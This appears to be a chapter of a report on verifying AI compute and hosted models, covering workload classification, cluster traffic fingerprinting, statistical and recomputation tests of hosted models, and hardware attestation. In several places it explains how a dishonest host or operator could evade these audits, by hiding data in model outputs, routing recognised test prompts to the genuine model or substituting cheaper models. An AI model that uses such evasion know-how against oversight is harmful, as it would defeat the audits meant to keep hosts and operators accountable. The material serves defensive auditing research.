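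Even a program that classifies jobs correctly 95% of the time might not be accurate enough. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs in a year, ten of which are training runs that it must report, and its program is equally accurate for both kinds of job. The program would catch nine or ten of the training runs, but it would also raise about 50 false alarms among the other 990 jobs, so roughly five out of six alarms would be wrong. If each alarm went straight to a regulator, honest customers would have good reason to complain.

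Heim and colleagues therefore propose that the provider compare the program's result with what the customer declared, and investigate if the two differ. This requires the provider to co-operate and the customer to accept the monitoring in its contract. A regulator might then learn whether a site was mainly training models or mainly answering requests.

Some work would still be hard to classify. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many answers, scores them, and uses the scores to adjust the model. While the model produces these answers, the machines are probably doing much the same thing as when they serve customers.

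### Recording a cluster's traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to check an operator that might be lying. They have in mind a treaty between countries that don't trust each other. An auditor would want to know that a data centre was running only the work its operator had declared, and the operator would want to keep its models and customers' data secret. The procedure has five steps:

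1. The operator and the auditor put a device on every cable between the cluster and the outside world.
2. The device overwrites the technical fields in each packet of data that someone could use to hide a message, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry one either.
3. It calculates a hash of the contents, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. It sends only the hashes to the auditor.
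4. The operator keeps the original data.
5. Later, the auditor picks some hashes and asks for the data behind them. The operator sends the data to a protected facility, which can check that they match the hashes and repeat the calculation without showing the auditor the contents.

The operator and the auditor do not have to trust the same processor. A simple optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the auditor, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building. The auditor can also confirm that the operator has not changed the hashes.

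The auditor can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If the operator has misreported a share *p* of its records and the auditor picks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 3,200 checks, the auditor has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre.

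The whole device exists only as a design, and Cankaya and colleagues say it still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that higher speed, so speed may not be the main obstacle.

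Hidden messages in the model's own answers are a greater problem. Two runs of the same model can give slightly different results, so the auditor has to tolerate some variation, which an operator could use to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the whole cluster is answering requests and the operator controls every answer. Developers could reduce the leak by making their models give exactly the same result each time, which some have begun to do.

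The design also assumes that the cluster has no other way to communicate, such as a hidden radio, so somebody would have to watch the building. The device could not stop the operator from running undeclared work inside, but would make the results harder to get out.

A cloud company is unlikely to accept all this for an ordinary hosting contract, and its customers might not want it to. The operator would have to store everything it might later need to produce, including users' requests, for as long as the agreement required. For example, a hospital's patient notes would stay in an archive even if the hospital had negotiated their prompt deletion.

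### Entries that measurement can confirm

The table shows how much each method could contribute to a register and what it would require.

| Method | Who must co-operate | What it can confirm | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Nobody | That a large site exists, where it is and its rough capacity | In use |
| On-site inspection | The site's owner | That particular chips are there | In use for export controls |
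| Location by signal delay | The chip maker and the owner | The rough position of a working chip | Prototype; Nvidia is developing a product |
| Audit of bills and allocations | The cloud company | The most that a customer could have computed there | Records exist; the audit is a proposal |
| Workload classification | The cloud company | The probable type of work | Tested on research data |
| Traffic recording | The site's operator and an auditor | Whether declared work matches the traffic | Design |

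At Beacon Point in Texas, satellite images should eventually show that Hut 8 has built the data halls, roughly when it finished them, and whether they have enough cooling for 704 megawatts of equipment. An inspector could then check that the chips inside are the ones Nvidia sold to Lambda. With Lambda's help, an auditor could estimate how much computing Anthropic had done there and perhaps tell whether it was mostly training.

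The other entries would depend on documents, because no measurement of the building can show that Nvidia holds the lease, whether Lambda may subcontract the work, or that either side can cancel most of the contract if Lambda fails to secure the site. Whether the machines are running Claude, and which version, is a question about the model rather than the hardware.

Measurement could still expose some false entries about capacity. If the contracts registered for one site added up to 1,500 megawatts of IT power and the cooling could support only 900, a regulator would know something was wrong. One company might have exaggerated, two might have registered the same machines, or some of the capacity might not exist yet. The regulator would have to ask for the contracts to find out which.

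## How far a hosted model can be checked

A hosting record might state that a neocloud runs Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for a hospital's software vendor. An auditor could not confirm this by counting the neocloud's chips and checking their location, because the same chips could be running a smaller model or a version of Llama 3.1 70B that needs less computation. The auditor can instead compare the model's answers with those of a known copy, repeat part of the calculation, or ask for a hardware-signed statement about the software.

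### How the served model can differ from the named one

A host that charges for a large model can save money by running a cheaper substitute. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. The host could replace the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama with the 70-billion-parameter version. It could also quantise the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory and often runs faster. To make detection harder, the host could send only some requests to the substitute.

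Hosts also make mistakes in running models they have named correctly, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites two examples. When Moonshot tested companies that hosted its open model Kimi K2, some matched Moonshot's own version only 61% to 72% of the time in how the model called outside tools. In Anthropic's own service, a fault that went unnoticed for weeks made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

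How well a customer can check a hosted model depends mainly on whether its weights, the numbers that make up the model, are public. Anyone with enough hardware can download Llama and compare a host's answers with those from their own copy, but only Anthropic and its hosts have Claude's weights. Customers who buy Claude from a reseller can compare the reseller's answers with those from Anthropic's own service, while customers of that service can only compare its current answers with earlier ones. That comparison might reveal a change, but not which version was right.

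### Comparing answers with a reference copy

Customers can't verify a hosted model just by asking it what it is. When Cai and colleagues asked four open models, the answers usually gave the right family and developer, but direct questions about the model's size or quantisation got a correct answer less than 5% of the time. A host can also instruct the model to give a different name.

Exam scores are not much better for detecting quantisation. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and an 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

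An auditor also can't expect identical answers from an honest host, even with the randomness turned off. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and how many other requests the machine is handling. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, the same model on the same software gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 attempts.

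Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare large sets of answers statistically:

1. The auditor chooses some prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, and collects about ten continuations of each from the reference copy.
2. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host, with the same settings.
3. A program takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character. This gives a similarity score, S.
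4. The program compares the average similarity within each group of answers with the similarity between the groups:

   **difference = S(reference, reference) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(reference, host)**

5. To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, the program shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and repeats the calculation. If the real difference is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the host fails.

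If the host's answers and the reference answers come from the same model, a host answer is about as similar to a reference answer as it is to another host answer, so the difference between the two similarities is close to zero.

In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that Gao and colleagues had either quantised or watermarked by adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text. It was much worse at telling 32-bit from 16-bit versions. Many hosts routinely use 16 bits, so in their audit of real services, Gao and colleagues failed a host only if its answers differed from those of both versions.

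That audit covered 31 endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one version of Llama as offered by one company. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. Each test cost less than a dollar.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A host that ignored the requested settings could produce a similar result, so this does not prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers.

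The result also depended on the prompts. Fireworks's hosted version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on the Wikipedia passages but failed on programming tasks and general instructions, so customers should test a host with prompts like those they plan to use.

Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider saw the results before publication. The code is public, so others can repeat the test, which is probably worth doing because the results are more than two years old.

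Cai and colleagues then tried the same kind of test against a dishonest host. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy and the rest from the original, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest host. With smaller models, it usually failed to detect the 8-bit copy even when all the answers came from it. The 77.4% in the earlier simulations is much higher, but it also covers cruder changes, such as 4-bit quantisation.

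A host might also recognise a well-known set of test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Customers can make this harder by using their own prompts.

### Testing resellers of closed models

Many customers reach closed models through relays, resellers that offer models from many developers through one account. The relay chooses where to send each request, and the customer sees only the answer. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheap test for these services.

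The test relies on the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number from a list, a model tends to pick some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. The auditor sends the relay five such questions, in 250 requests altogether, and compares the pattern of choices with that of the developer's own service. When combining the results, the method gives the most weight to the question with the clearest difference, because two models may differ on only one of the five.

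Miao and colleagues tried this with 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, substituting each model for each of the other 15. They report high detection rates across these 240 pairs. For the four models whose costs they calculated, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 if the auditor had already stored the developer's pattern.

A relay or vendor can fail the test while using the right model if it adds its own instructions to a request or changes the settings. The hospital's software vendor almost certainly adds instructions. A relay could also recognize the test's short, unusual questions and send them to the genuine model. Miao and colleagues can estimate what share of requests a relay diverts, but they tested this only in simulations and assumed that the relay treats every request alike.

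Resellers sometimes serve something different from what they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test from Gao and colleagues to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's on both mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the answers the auditor collected.

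These comparisons use the developer's own service as the standard. If Anthropic replaced Claude with a quantised version everywhere, an honest relay would still match Anthropic's service, so the comparison would not detect the change.

### Repeating part of the calculation

A model writes an answer one token at a time, but it can process a finished text all at once, which is faster. An auditor with a copy of the model can therefore check an answer for less than it cost to write. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, have the host keep a small record for this purpose:

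1. After every 32 tokens, the host takes the 128 largest values from the model's last internal layer and packs them into 258 bytes.
2. The auditor runs the reference copy over the prompt and the finished answer, and reads the values in the same layer.
3. A program compares the two sets. Computers store such a number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a string of more precise digits. The answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the precise digits are too far apart.

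Ong and colleagues use the largest values because rounding errors affect them least. The method made no mistakes in their experiments. Honest runs on different GPUs and software produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. When the researchers secretly added an instruction to the prompt, they found at least 67, even when the instruction only told the model to praise tacos. They chose the limit of 38 mismatches after seeing some of the same results, which makes the lack of mistakes less impressive, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide enough that this probably matters little.

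The host needs only about 8 bytes of storage and a quarter of a millisecond per token. Estimates of how much computing time the auditor saves vary. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on machines its developers did not control, puts checking at up to 100 times faster than writing. Karvonen and colleagues say that a machine typically reads tokens three to five times as fast as it writes them. The *INTELLECT-2* project also saved money by checking random batches. It rewarded the machines' owners for valid work and penalized them for invalid work, and they could not tell which batches it would check.

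Small changes are harder to catch. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions, and expect a small amount of extra training to be difficult to detect.

The host can also cheat by writing the answer with a small model, running the large model over the finished text and submitting the large model's values. These would match the auditor's, because the method shows only that the large model has processed the text. The host would save less than if it used the small model alone, since it must still run the large model once over all the text.

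Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking how the host chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the host and the auditor start from the same seed, a number that determines all the random ones, they should nearly always pick the same token. In practice, they agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Where they differ, the auditor calculates:

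**gap = total for the auditor's token − total for the host's token**

Rounding produces an occasional small gap, while a different model produces more and larger gaps, which add up over many tokens. With 300 tokens, roughly a page of text, the method could distinguish a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second method, which compares compressed internal values much as TOPLOC does, needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version, but the host has to record those values.

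Customers of open models can already use a simple form of the first method without the host's help. If they turn off the randomness, they can check whether the host picked the highest-scoring token each time. A dishonest host could serve the right model for these requests and a cheaper one for the rest, so customers need control of the seed to check ordinary requests.

All these methods require the model's weights. Anthropic could use the methods to check the cloud providers that host Claude, and an Anthropic employee co-wrote *DiFR*. A hospital that uses Claude would have to trust Anthropic's report of the result.

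### An invented audit

Suppose that a host sends 5% of its requests to a cheaper model. An auditor picks 100 requests at random and checks each answer separately, with a method that catches half of the substitutions it sees. The chance that any one of these requests went to the substitute and fails the check is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. If the samples are independent, the chance of catching at least one is:

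**1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%**

That doesn't account for false alarms. The table compares this host with an honest one, assuming the method also wrongly flags 2% of genuine answers.

| | Honest host | Host that substitutes 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sampled answer fails | 2% | 4.4% |
| Expected failures among 100 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 87% | 99% |
| Chance of at least five failures | 5% | 45% |

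A single failure now means very little, because an honest host would fail at least once in 87% of audits. If the auditor accuses a host only after five failures, it will rarely accuse an honest one, but it will miss the dishonest host more than half the time.

A larger sample helps. In 1,000 answers from each host, the auditor would expect about 20 failures from the honest host and 44 from the dishonest one. Chance would usually change these counts by only four to six, so the auditor could normally tell the two hosts apart.

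Harmless changes in precision are a worse problem. Suppose the honest host moves to new GPUs that round numbers differently, and the rate of false alarms rises from 2% to 4.4%. The honest host would then fail as often as the dishonest one, and the auditor could not tell them apart by checking more answers.

When Karvonen and colleagues ran one of their models on different software with the same weights, the results differed about as much as when they compressed part of the model's working memory to 8 bits. They left that software out of their main group of honest hosts and concluded that users must decide which differences they will accept. A hosting record could make this easier by stating the precision and software as well as the model's name, so that the auditor could set up a matching reference copy.

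The calculation also assumes that the host cannot tell which requests the auditor will check. If it can, it will send those to the right model, and the chance of catching it falls to nearly zero.

### Statements signed by the hardware

Some processors can run software in an enclave, a sealed area that even the owner of the machine should be unable to read or alter. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have this feature, which the industry calls confidential computing. A customer could use it to check a host before sending any data:

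1. When the enclave starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the exact software in the enclave. The host can include the model's weights.
2. The hardware signs the hash with the chip's secret key. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with a published list of approved versions.
4. If they match, the customer encrypts the request so that only the enclave can read it.

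Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 to measure how much the enclave reduces output. The reduction was about 3% with 64 requests at a time and about 15% with a single request, but commercial hosts normally serve many customers at once. The figures may differ for a larger model spread across many chips.

Attestation can also work for closed models, because a hash identifies the weights without revealing them. The customer still needs the developer to say which hash belongs to which model. If a host's attestation gave a hash for Claude, only Anthropic could confirm it was correct.

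Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, adds a public log of software. The system handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple publishes the software that the system's servers run and records the hash of each version in the log, which no one can alter undetected. The user's device sends a request only to a server whose attestation matches an entry in the log. Apple could not easily send one user's requests to a version that copied them, because that version would also have to appear in the log.

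The user must still trust Apple, which designs the chips and the software and runs the service. More generally, according to Cai and colleagues, attestation moves the customer's trust from the host to the hardware manufacturer. Someone who stole the manufacturer's keys or found a flaw in the enclave could produce a convincing false attestation. Publishing the software also helps only if somebody competent reads it, because a hash shows which program the server is running but not whether that program stores the requests it receives.

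### What was ready in 2026

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September companion to the earlier paper on hardware, rates 20 ways of governing AI models in use. The ratings draw on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented, mostly in May 2026. The table shows the five most relevant to hosting. The taxonomy has no separate entries for tests of answers or for recomputation.

| Mechanism | What it could show | Ansari's rating | Offered by the four companies |
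|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation from an enclave | Which software and model ran there | Near-term: two to three years | Google and Amazon sell enclaves, but not as part of their model services |
| A certificate for each answer | Which input, model and enclave produced it | Needs research: five to ten years | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the host did the calculation correctly, without revealing the model or the input | Needs research: five to ten years | No |
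| Signatures on reasoning and tool calls | That the provider's system produced them and nobody altered them | Deployable now | Anthropic and Google |
| Records of the region | Where the provider received and routed a request | Deployable now | Amazon, Anthropic and Google, in part |

Ansari blames the lack of attestation on the companies' product decisions, since the technology already exists. Zero-knowledge proofs are still far from practical. Ong and colleagues estimate that, with one leading method, a host would need about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, and the customer would then need 18 days to check the proof.

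The rating "deployable" means that a large provider already uses the underlying technology, not that a customer can rely on it against a dishonest host. For example, the signatures let Anthropic's system recognise Claude's earlier reasoning when a customer sends it back, but they don't prove to an outsider where an answer came from. Ansari found none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a state that runs the model itself and is determined to cheat.

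These are one researcher's judgements. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious about the other two.

A customer of an open model can already find out, for less than a dollar, whether a host's answers differ noticeably from those of the published model. With the host's help, it can also check individual answers. A customer who buys a closed model from a reseller can cheaply compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's service. For a customer who buys directly from the developer, attestation is the most promising option, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented an attestation service.

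None of these tests would directly show a customer who built the model underneath a product, which is what Cursor's users wanted to know about Composer 2. But Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family tend to write alike, so comparing Composer 2's output with that of other models might have given those users a hint.

### What a passed test leaves unknown

Suppose the hospital's vendor tests its neocloud and finds no difference from Llama 3.1 70B. This gives some support to the entry for the model but none to the entry for the provider. Llama should give the same answers on another company's machines as on the neocloud's own, so the test would probably have come out the same if the neocloud had rented machines or passed the work to a subcontractor.

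The test also doesn't show where the model ran. The region records in Ansari's table show where a provider received a request and where it sent the request, but not which machine processed it. Attestation could help by tying an answer to a particular processor, but the hospital would still need to know who owned the processor and where it was.

Testing a model's answers also doesn't show who can read the data. An enclave can keep the host's staff out, but it does not protect text that has passed through other companies first. The vendor reads the hospital's notes before sending them to the model, and so does any reseller in between, unless the hospital's own software encrypts them for the enclave. A reseller that forwarded every request unchanged to Anthropic could keep a copy of every patient's notes and still normally pass the test from Miao and colleagues, because its answers really would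 come from Claude.
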